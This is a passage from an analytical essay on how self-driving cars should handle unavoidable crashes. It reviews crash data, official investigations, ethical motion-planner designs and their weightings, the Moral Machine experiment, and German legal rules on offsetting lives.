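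| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

A car that swerved into a wall to spare pedestrians would add to the single-vehicle row, which contains only two crashes, so Waymo's cars either hardly ever do this or do it without injuring anyone. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and their number has fallen much less than that of other types. Davnall expects hard braking to cause this type of crash, but the figures don't separate crashes that followed an emergency stop from the rest.

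The data also do not show that braking explains the low number of injured pedestrians, because driving more slowly near parked cars would have a similar effect. They come from surface streets, where Davnall's argument is strongest, so they provide little evidence about steering at motorway speeds.

The figures are Waymo's own, although it takes the crashes from reports that federal rules require. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, provides an outside check. IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' vehicles with the automation engaged. They judged that a human driver would be likely to report only 22% of them to the police, given their severity. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human, over about 50 million miles.

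Waymo's (2022) account of its collision avoidance testing begins with the moment when a driver has to "urgently brake or swerve", so Waymo considers swerving as well as braking. Engineers stage an event on a closed track, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a group and into the car's path. They then reproduce it in simulation and change people's positions or speeds to make an urgent manoeuvre more likely to be necessary. Waymo uses these tests to compare how well its software and human drivers avoid crashes or make them less severe. The same method could produce swerve-or-brake dilemmas, but Waymo does not describe testing how its cars choose between people.

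### The official investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, is also examining the Santa Monica crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, had described the Suburban as double-parked. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked, struck her near its front-right headlight, and stopped in its lane.

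The Waymo had just dropped off its only passenger at the school, so it had no occupant to weigh against the child. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car at 17 mph can stop in 3.7 m but needs 5.4 m to move 2 m sideways. A smaller sideways move might have been enough, because the point of impact suggests that the child had almost crossed in front of the car. But the queue of cars was on the Waymo's left, and steering right would have taken it in the direction she was moving.

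Driving 2 mph slower before braking would probably have made more difference than any plausible swerve. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, whereas stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the place where the Waymo struck her. The adjacent school zone, which had a 15 mph limit, ended only about 40 feet before the crash site. This doesn't show that Waymo was at fault, since its car was below the limit that applied.

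The Robot Report had difficulty checking Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed, because the company had not released a video. The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school camera, so its investigators may be able to test the claim.

A separate investigation concerns danger to children in a case with no forced choice. NHTSA (2025) describes a Waymo car that drove around a school bus and past its extended crossing arm, close to students who were getting off, when it could have waited. Waymo issued a software recall that year, and Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported in November that the regulator was questioning whether the recall had worked.

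The best-known crash involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, is harder to classify. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), a human driver caused a hit-and-run in which a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Even if the car couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, it could have avoided dragging them by staying where it was after the impact.

### Recognising a forced choice

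To show that a crash was a real swerve-or-brake dilemma, an investigator would have to establish that:

1. When the car could first have detected the danger, it was already too close to stop.
2. Another manoeuvre would have missed the person it hit, given the car's speed, the grip and the space available.
3. That manoeuvre would have endangered somebody else.

Video and a record of the car's speed would help an investigator check the first two conditions. The third requires knowing where everyone else was, including people the car never came near. To find out whether the software compared the victims, the investigator would also need a log of the paths it rejected and why each got its score.

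None of the crashes above meets all three conditions. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg could have stopped, so that case fails the first. The Santa Monica crash may meet the first, but the second is doubtful and there is no evidence for the third. The robotaxi that left the road to avoid an oncoming vehicle fails the third, because its escape route was clear.

*Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay by a former member of Google's self-driving project, calls the dilemma "ridiculously rare" and says that solving it is on nobody's priority list. The essay gives no figures, but Waymo's data allow a rough estimate. Waymo's cars had nine pedestrian or single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries. If all nine had posed the dilemma, it would arise once every 30 million miles, or once every 2,500 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. A fleet covering two million miles a week,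 as Waymo's did in 2025, would still face it once every 15 weeks. The real rate is probably much lower, since most such crashes have no second potential victim, but the count leaves out cyclists and any dilemma that ended without an injury.

Because justified swerves are rare, even occasional false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a swerve would be justified once in 100 million miles, and the software wrongly concludes that it is justified once in 20 million. The car would then make five mistaken swerves for every correct one, perhaps endangering someone on the pavement to avoid a shadow. Davnall makes the related point that designers must judge a rule by what it does across every car of a model. On city streets, the risk of mistaken swerves is a better reason to brake every time than tyre grip alone. It is a weaker reason on a motorway when the next lane is clearly empty, because a needless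 lane change there endangers hardly anyone.

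## Moral weights inside the motion planner

A motion planner's score for a path is a weighted sum of penalties for factors such as delay, harsh braking and the risk of a collision. The weights determine how much of one penalty the planner will accept to reduce another. If a second of delay adds 1 to the score and a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone adds 5, the car will wait up to five seconds to avoid that risk. A moral rule added to the score also needs a weight.

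### Three moral policies in a Markov decision process

In France, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, left ordinary driving to a standard planner and brought in a moral rule only when every available action would cause a collision. Their planner is a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present situation, the action chosen and chance. The situation consists of the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle. At each step, the software chooses one of three accelerations and one of five steering rates. The car usually goes where the software steers it, with a probability of 0.8, but it may end up slightly to either side, with a probability of 0.1 each. The software finds the best action with this formula:

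value of a situation = the highest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + discount factor × average value of the situations that could follow)

The reward rises as the car makes progress along its route, and falls if the car breaks a traffic rule or gets too close to someone. The penalty for getting too close is about ten times the penalty for breaking a rule, so the car won't accept a likely collision just to stay out of the opposite lane.

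If a collision is unavoidable, the software calculates an expected harm for each road user instead:

harm = physical vulnerability × change in velocity during the collision

expected harm of an action = the sum, over the situations that could follow, of (probability × harm)

When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes velocity more and so suffers more harm. De Moura and colleagues assume that a pedestrian takes on the car's full velocity and that the car's occupants are unharmed. They then offer three policies for choosing an action:

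- The utilitarian policy selects the lowest total expected harm.
- The contractarian policy, based on Rawls, starts from the action with the most equal harms (the lowest standard deviation). It then reduces the largest harm as far as it can without increasing anybody else's.
- The egalitarian policy multiplies each person's expected harm by the square of its distance from the average, and selects the lowest sum.

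On Danaher's street, if harm is measured as one minus the chance of survival, the utilitarian policy selects swerving into the wall, because the total harm is 1.03, compared with 3.81 for braking. The other two policies select braking, which has a lower standard deviation (0.376, compared with 0.392 for swerving) and a lower egalitarian score (0.14, compared with 0.61).

De Moura and colleagues tested the policies in a simulation where two pedestrians step out and the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then placed an oncoming vehicle directly in front of the car. They set everyone's vulnerability to 1, so the expected harms below are in metres per second.

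| | Car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian choice** | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Contractarian choice** | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.73 |
| **Egalitarian choice** | 0.43 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.82 |
| **An action the egalitarian policy rejected** | 0.39 | 4.69 | 0 | 0.74 |

The last two rows show a serious flaw in the egalitarian formula. The action it selected is worse for all four road users than the one it rejected, yet it scores better, at 46 instead of 50. Hitting the second pedestrian raises the average harm, which brings the first pedestrian closer to the average and reduces the penalty for inequality. Philosophers call this levelling down. De Moura and colleagues recognise that this policy had the worst consequences of the three and suggest trying another formula.

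The contractarian choice is also worse for everyone than the utilitarian one. The contractarian policy would presumably have taken the better option if that option had been available, but the same manoeuvre has different expected harms under each policy, apparently because the figures include what the car would do at its next step, which depends on the policy. A rule that seems reasonable for a single choice can therefore do badly over a sequence of choices.

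Another test suggests that looking further ahead may matter more than the choice of policy. The planner looked only two seconds ahead, so in one run the car pulled out around the pedestrians without checking that it could get back into its lane, and it hit a wall. With one more step, the planner found a path with no collision, but the calculation took about 800 seconds instead of 60.

### The Munich planner

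Engineers at the Technical University of Munich wanted moral considerations to influence every path, including those where a crash is unlikely. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car. As in Krügel and Uhl's survey, every position distributes the risk, even if nobody intended it to.

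The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* generates a set of possible paths and estimates every road user's risk on each one:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It rises with the change in velocity, with a separate, steeper curve for people outside vehicles. The formula leaves out age and gender, in line with the German rules on automated driving.

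The planner then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, certain to collide, too risky, and valid. A path is too risky if its risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, R_max. The car may take such a path only if there is nothing better, so it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking exceeded R_max. When no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and progress and compares paths by risk alone. The engineers leave the value of R_max to public debate because it reflects how much risk a society accepts in exchange for mobility.

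The risk cost has four parts. The table below gives the versions from Maximilian Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, which Derek Leben helped examine. Here n is the number of road users.

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total risk (B) | Sum of everyone's risks ÷ n |
| Equal treatment (E) | Average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs |
| Priority to the worst-off (M) | (Greatest harm to anyone)^γ, where γ is at least 1 |
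| Responsibility (D) | Sum of (r × risk) ÷ n, where r is a person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1 |

risk cost = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − w_B × D

Geisslinger's 2024 thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why no part is enough by itself. Equal treatment alone would select two certain deaths over a tiny risk to one person, because the two people who die face the same risk. The worst-off part ignores probability, so by itself it would accept near-certain severe harm to a crowd to avoid a remote chance of slightly worse harm to one person.

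To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking the law. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the road user is responsible for avoiding it, and the planner gives their risk less weight. This resembles Kauppinen's principle of liability, but the planner considers only the road user's conduct, not the reason for it. The engineers say a car can't be expected to determine that reason.

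In the 2022 preprint, B is divided by the number of road users, n, but the responsibility part, D, is not. With five road users, B gives each person's risk a weight of 1/5, and D subtracts that person's r from this weight. If r is above 0.2, the combined weight is negative, so B and D together would reward the car for increasing that person's risk. Geisslinger warns of this danger in the thesis and divides D by n, which leaves each person's risk with a positive weight of (1 − r)/n.

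### Where the weights come from

The 2022 preprint gave the principles equal weights as an example. For the thesis, Geisslinger estimated the weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them German men in their twenties. Participants made nine choices between two ways of distributing risk across two strangers. Here is one of them:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | B | E | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
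| **Option A** | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | Safe | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| **Option B** | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Total risk is the same, so the answer shows whether the participant cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst injury. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% of random sets of answers. Participants differed widely, and Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise rather than a consensus.

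The 0.35 also means something different in the survey and in the car. The survey questions use the greatest harm as it stands, while the planner raises it to the power γ, which the survey didn't cover. Geisslinger chose γ by experiment to bring this term into the same range as the others, which are usually very small because most collisions are unlikely.

### Danaher's street as a cost function

To apply the formula to Danaher's street, suppose that the car is certain to hit either the pedestrians or the wall, and treat one minus each person's chance of survival as both their harm and their risk. Both paths end in a collision, so the planner compares them on risk alone. With γ at 1 and nobody responsible, the three remaining parts are:

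| | B | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake, hit the pedestrians** | 0.762 | 0.376 | 0.95 |
| **Swerve, hit the wall** | 0.206 | 0.392 | 0.99 |

Total risk favours swerving by 0.556. The worst-off part favours braking by only 0.04, and equal treatment by 0.016. If the planner uses only B and M, braking is cheaper when

0.762 × w_B + 0.95 × w_M < 0.206 × w_B + 0.99 × w_M

which means that w_M must be about 14 times w_B. With the survey weights and all three parts, braking costs 0.78 and swerving 0.50, so the car hits the wall. Leben's maximin always brakes here, but giving the worst-off a weight of 0.35 is nowhere near enough to reproduce his verdict.

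Geisslinger and colleagues applied their original formula to the classic trolley problem. If death is certain on either track, the equal-treatment and worst-off terms are the same for both options, so any positive weight on total risk makes the car spare the five. On Danaher's street, however, the outcome depends on the exact weights and on some choices that look purely technical.

Raising the exponent γ from 1 to 10 makes the worst-off person nearly eight times as influential, even though the exponent is meant to put the numbers on a similar scale. The worst-off part becomes 0.60 for braking and 0.90 for swerving, so w_M has to be only about 1.8 times w_B for the car to brake.

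Another is the decision to divide by n. The 2021 version added up everyone's risks, while the later ones average them so that the cost doesn't grow with the number of road users. But the average also depends on people who are in no danger. Suppose w_M is 10 times w_B. With the five people on Danaher's street, the car swerves. Adding two bystanders who are equally safe under both actions reduces the difference in average risk from 0.556 to 0.397. The worst-off part, once multiplied by its weight of 10, still favours braking by 0.40, so the car now brakes and hits the four pedestrians. No defensible moral theory would let the presence of two people who are safe either way change that decision.

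The worst-off part also depends on how the danger is split between the chance of a collision and the harm it would cause. The calculation above treats the pedestrians' 0.95 and the passenger's 0.99 as the harm from a collision that is certain to happen. If they were instead the chances of a collision that is certain to kill, the greatest harm would be 1 under both actions, and the worst-off part would no longer favour either. Leben's rule treats the two situations identically because it uses only the chance of survival.

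If the pedestrians are crossing illegally, the responsibility part can reverse the decision. With the survey weights, the car brakes when each pedestrian's r is above about 0.70. Geisslinger leaves the values of r to future research, although failing to signal should presumably count for less than running a red light.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The thesis compares six versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some come from recorded traffic, and others are deliberately difficult. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions. Harm is roughly the probability of a serious injury, so a total of 15 means about 15 expected serious injuries.

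| What the planner minimises | The car | Everyone else | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total risk only** | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| **Inequality only** | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| **Greatest harm only** | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| **All three, with the survey weights** | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| **The car's own risk only** | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
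| **No risk at all** | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish version, the combined version more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, from 3.41 to 1.50, but raises the harm to the car by 0.51. It also raises the harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23. These two figures come from subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to everyone outside the car. Total harm falls by only 2%.

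The version that minimises only the greatest harm did very badly. It is supposed to protect the worst-off, but it harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish version did. This is evidence against ignoring probability more than against Leben's proposal, which takes probability into account by using people's chances of survival.

The results give little reason to prefer the combined version to one that minimises total risk alone. The combination lowers harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 but raises total harm by 0.31. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the totals come from a limited number of collisions. Considering risk at all has a much larger effect, reducing total harm from 28.68 to about 15.

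In the simulation, other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so a vehicle may slowly run into the back of the car when a real driver would have braked. For this reason, the engineers left the responsibility part out of the tests, and there is no evidence of how it would work in traffic. The thesis did test the maximum acceptable risk, which reduced overall risk but had little effect on how the risk was distributed.

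### Are these still moral principles?

The Munich planner appeared in a journal in February 2023. Later that year, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised it in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to the summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

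Geisslinger and his co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply, but his thesis contains the start of one. He writes that philosophers look for ultimate, consistent solutions while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. He also argues that the principles should be combined because they conflict, since each corrects the others' worst mistakes.

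A weighted sum is a reasonable answer to the charge of conflict, since it is one way to decide when total risk and the worst-off part conflict, as they do on Danaher's street. It is a weaker answer to the charge about context. Rawls's argument for maximin, if it works, gives the worst-off absolute priority, so it doesn't support a weight of 0.35. Rawls also applied the principle to the basic institutions of a society, while the planner applies it to the severity of a possible injury, whatever its probability. The weights therefore need their own justification, and so far the only support for them is a small survey.

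Paulo and Kirchmair returned to the subject in a 2025 book, where they advise policymakers that "Regulation needs to talk to code". Hölzer (2025), reviewing the book in *Enter Technico*, agrees but complains that they only hint at how, and argues that braking should be the default in a crash. Danaher's street gives some idea of how detailed a Munich-type regulation would need to be. A law that listed the principles and their weights but did not specify the exponent or which bystanders to count would let manufacturers determine whom the car hits.

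### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. They give the example of a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot and cutting in. The car's sensors may show enough room, but the other driver can't see the car coming. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems unfair, because its harm formula already gives higher figures to lighter vehicles and to people outside vehicles. The new element in their criticism is other road users' uncertainty about what the car will do next.

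Their planner can minimise three costs. The egoistic cost uses the risk to the car, based on how well the car can predict others. The altruistic cost uses the risk to others, based on how well they could predict the car. The collective cost is the average of the two, so it is proportional to the sum of all these risks. This makes it close to the total-risk part of the Munich planner, and a planner minimising it would also swerve on Danaher's street, given the same survival chances.

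Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective planner did.

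Considering other people's uncertainty didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle when they couldn't.

The percentages describe estimated risk, not crashes, and a planner that minimises the collective cost should score well on that measure. No established method exists for estimating how uncertain another driver is about the car, so the researchers set this by hand at low, moderate or high. The other vehicles again follow fixed paths, so the simulation omits the main reason to worry about surprising drivers, which is that they may brake or swerve. Still, the study shows that a small sacrifice by the car can bring a larger proportional benefit to others in ordinary traffic, where no one has to choose a victim.

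### Learning the rule from human preferences

All these planners need someone to write down the moral terms. A planner could instead learn them from human judgments, as chatbots learn from people's preferences between answers. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this for crashes in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their software takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. The researchers did not let it brake or accelerate, even though braking would still reduce the impact speed.

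The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model then gave each action a score s that fitted their answers according to a standard formula:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. The software learned to choose actions with a high reward. These scores made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety rules made up the other 30%.

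Mbrice and colleagues compared the software's choices with a utilitarian answer key, which selects the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. The software matched the key in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it on fixed rewards instead of human feedback, its agreement with the key peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the software learned this preference.

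The study is too small to establish that. The 42.5% is 17 scenarios out of 40, which is consistent with a true rate between about 29% and 58%. Swerving left is correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so software that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set. The trained software never swerved left. A bias towards self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would avoid one side, but a failure in training might. Mbrice and colleagues say in one place that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, and in another that the result is not an artefact of model failure.

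The answer key makes the result even harder to interpret. It counts only injured pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to spare them should usually match it. Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only two raters, there is no way to separate general preferences from those of the two individuals. They also tested a Kantian version, but its correct answer was always to stay on course, so its success shows only that the software could learn to give the same answer every time.

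At most, the experiment illustrates that training on human preferences can produce software that departs from the rule its designers intended. A larger study could compare the raters' answers with the key before any training to test whether the raters caused the departure. If their answers differed from the key, the disagreement would be moral, and if they mostly matched it, the training would be at fault.

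## Objections to choosing victims in advance, and what the law says

Engineers set a planner's weights before anyone is in danger, either by hand or by training them on people's preferences, and those weights influence whom a car will hit. Critics object that this choice is premeditated, that it burdens the same people every time, that it offsets one life against another, and that ethicists have no right to make it.

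### Premeditation

A driver who swerves into someone in an emergency has no time to think. An engineer who programs a car to do the same has months, and knows that the program may one day kill somebody. In outline, the objection is:

1. People excuse a driver who kills someone in a split-second emergency, because the driver acted by reflex.
2. An engineer who programs the same manoeuvre acts after deliberation.
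3. Killing someone after deliberation is worse than killing them by reflex.
4. So programming the manoeuvre is worse than performing it by reflex, even if the victim is the same.

Engineers still face the objection if they don't plan for such cases. A car might be waiting for some children to cross when its sensors detect a truck about to hit it from behind. If the car follows a sensible rule for avoiding rear-end collisions and turns out of the way, the truck will hit the children. The deaths would look premeditated if the engineer had foreseen this outcome, and like the result of negligence if not.

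German criminal lawyers discussed similar cases before Foot. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and will kill somebody whether he steers left, right or straight on. In 1951, Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Neither thought the person should be punished. But they were judging someone after the event, and excusing the official doesn't mean recommending that railways install switches to do the same thing automatically.

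The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, made the same point about cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In the commission's view, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability in retrospect, from the particular circumstances, and an engineer can't readily turn such a judgment into a general instruction.

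The third step is the weak one. Deliberation makes a murder worse because the murderer had time to give up a wicked aim. When somebody will be hurt whatever happens, deliberating beforehand is usually good, which is why hospitals write triage rules before a disaster. Unlike a driver, the engineer can't cite panic as an excuse, but an excuse is needed only if the decision is bad. The objection therefore shows that a crash rule needs a justification, and leaves open whether one can be found.

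### Targeting a kind of person

A related objection is that a crash rule selects targets. A car designed to put its occupants first would hit the lightest object available, which might be a child. A car designed to protect everyone else would hit a sturdy vehicle rather than a flimsy one, so people who bought a Volvo for its safety would be in the same position as the motorcyclist with the helmet.

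In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the German commission answers the charge of choosing victims in advance. The member says that nobody may decide to bring about a particular person's death, but that general programming to reduce casualties is different because the programmers neither know the victims nor classify them beforehand.

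Not knowing who the victims will be isn't enough to answer the objection that a rule chooses them in advance. A rule to hit the sturdier vehicle names nobody, but it classifies people, and Volvo owners could work out today that it puts them at greater risk. A rule to save the larger group is less like targeting, because people move between larger and smaller groups all the time. The objection still partly applies, since someone who drives to work alone every day will usually be in the smaller group.

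### One rule copied into every car

Programming every car to steer towards sturdy cars would affect people's safety, though one driver with that habit would make almost no difference. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu calls this kind of effect structural discrimination, because identical software responds the same way each time and the harm keeps falling on the same groups.

Suppose there are 1,000 crashes in which a car must hit either a sturdy vehicle or a light one, each with only a driver inside. The driver of a sturdy vehicle dies in 20% of the crashes where it is hit, and the driver of a light one dies in 50%. These numbers are invented.

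| | Deaths in sturdy vehicles | Deaths in light vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human drivers, who hit each kind half the time** | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| **Every car hits the sturdy vehicle** | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| **Every car hits the light vehicle** | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Always hitting the sturdy vehicle saves 150 lives but doubles the deaths among people who drive one. Those drivers have a real complaint, but the risk was also uneven with human drivers, when people in light vehicles were two and a half times as likely to die. Drawing lots would bring back both that imbalance and the 150 deaths.

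Every uniform rule burdens some groups more than others. Counting lives burdens people who travel alone, and always braking in lane burdens people who end up in the road, including children who run out. So the objection can't be a reason to have no rule, but it is a good reason to check which groups a rule burdens across the whole fleet, and to be suspicious of the rule when a burdened group is already badly off or its members can't leave it.

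Some of these patterns come from how well the car detects people, not from its crash rules. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that software recognises a group less reliably if its training data contain few examples of that group. To correct this, engineers have to label people by category and test performance separately for features such as size or skin tone. They may therefore need to use personal features during development to prevent those features from affecting whom the car hits.

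### The Moral Machine

The largest study of whether personal features should matter is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. In one dilemma, the car could continue into two men, a girl and a boy crossing on a red light, or swerve into three elderly people and a man crossing on green. The researchers varied nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether people were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site ran in ten languages and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

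The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters, which Hölzer describes as Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (many countries in the Far East) and Southern (Latin America and countries with French influence). Too few Africans took part for a separate African cluster to appear. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one, so a manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to weigh a child's age differently in different countries.

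The experiment didn't let anyone refuse to discriminate. Bigman and Kurt Gray tested the effect of this in a study of fewer than 1,000 people. When they forced participants to choose, 79.7% preferred to save people of high social status. When participants could also choose to treat both sides equally, this fell to 12.7%. If the other 87.3% had been indifferent and split evenly under the forced choice, about 56% would have favored people of high status. Many people therefore seem to have a preference that they express when they must choose but don't want a car to act on. Opinion was more divided on age, with 61.1% choosing equal treatment.

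The same study's finding on group size is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reports that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equality, according to Hölzer. He checked the study's supplementary material and found the two figures apparently reversed. If he is right, the book loses a central piece of evidence, since its epilogue suggests that the preference for saving the larger group may be its most important finding. Other evidence for the preference is more modest, such as Bonnefon's fourth survey, which also offered random choice as an option.

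Even a reliable survey would not settle whether the law should follow it. Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler argue that it shouldn't. According to a summary of their article by the IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, policymakers who adopted the Moral Machine's findings would violate human dignity and basic principles of human rights law, including the equal right to life and the ban on discrimination. Lütge had served on the German commission, whose rules forbid distinctions by age or gender.

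John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, is harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what cars can decide and about the nature of morality and law, including the idea that the goal is to discover public morality and program cars to match.

These criticisms are convincing on social status, gender and age, because equal rights should protect people from a majority's preference for saving others. They are less damaging to the experiment itself. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind it, has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such results for policy. The criticisms also have little bearing on whether a car may save five people rather than one, since that choice doesn't require ranking people by personal features.

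### Offsetting one life against another

The German commission dealt with personal features and numbers in the same rule. Four of its twenty rules bear directly on the swerve-or-brake dilemma:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| **5** | Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise in the first place, for example through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and warning signals. |
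| **7** | Human life has top priority. As far as is technically feasible, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. |
| **8** | A decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour. It can't be clearly standardised, or programmed so that it is "ethically unquestionable". |
| **9** | In an unavoidable accident, a car must make no distinction by personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution) and must not offset victims against one another. However, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." Those who take part in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who don't. |

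One sentence of Rule 9 appears to forbid counting lives, and the next appears to allow it. The ban on offsetting lives against each other comes from Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because the state would have been treating the innocent people on board as mere instruments. Applied to cars, the argument is that a person's life may not be weighed against other lives, so a rule that kills one person to save several is impermissible.

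To explain why cars might still be programmed to reduce the number of victims, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compares such programming with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so vaccination is in everyone's interest. Similarly, a crash rule could be in the interest of even the people it later kills, provided it reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure".

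That condition is very hard to meet. In the toy model of ethics settings, replacing selfish cars with harm-minimising ones lowers Anna's yearly risk but doubles Ben's from 0.5 to 1 in a million, because Ben rarely walks near traffic.

A defender could compare crash rules with human driving instead. Suppose Ben's yearly risk of dying on the road is 40 in a million among human drivers and 8 in a million among self-driving cars, before adding the risk from dilemmas. He is much better off with self-driving cars whether the crash rule adds 0.5 or 1 in a million. But the vaccine argument then supports every crash rule that comes with a safe enough car, including a selfish one, and gives no particular reason to prefer a rule that counts lives.

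If not knowing the victims is enough to justify a crash rule, it should also have been enough to save the law that the court struck down. The commission's member told TUM that the hijacked plane is different because it contains real people whom we can identify. But that law was also a general rule, passed before anyone knew which plane terrorists might hijack. Most people could find themselves either on such a plane or beneath it, so the law might have made everyone safer on average.

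A better distinction is how certain the deaths are. Everyone on the plane would have died, while a swerving car usually imposes only a risk of death. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to this difference in its ruling on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. It held that the decision to use gas against the hostage-takers didn't violate the hostages' right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. The comparison is imperfect, since the gas was meant to save the people it endangered. The distinction also doesn't separate the plane from Danaher's case, where the passenger has a 0.01 chance of surviving a crash into the wall.

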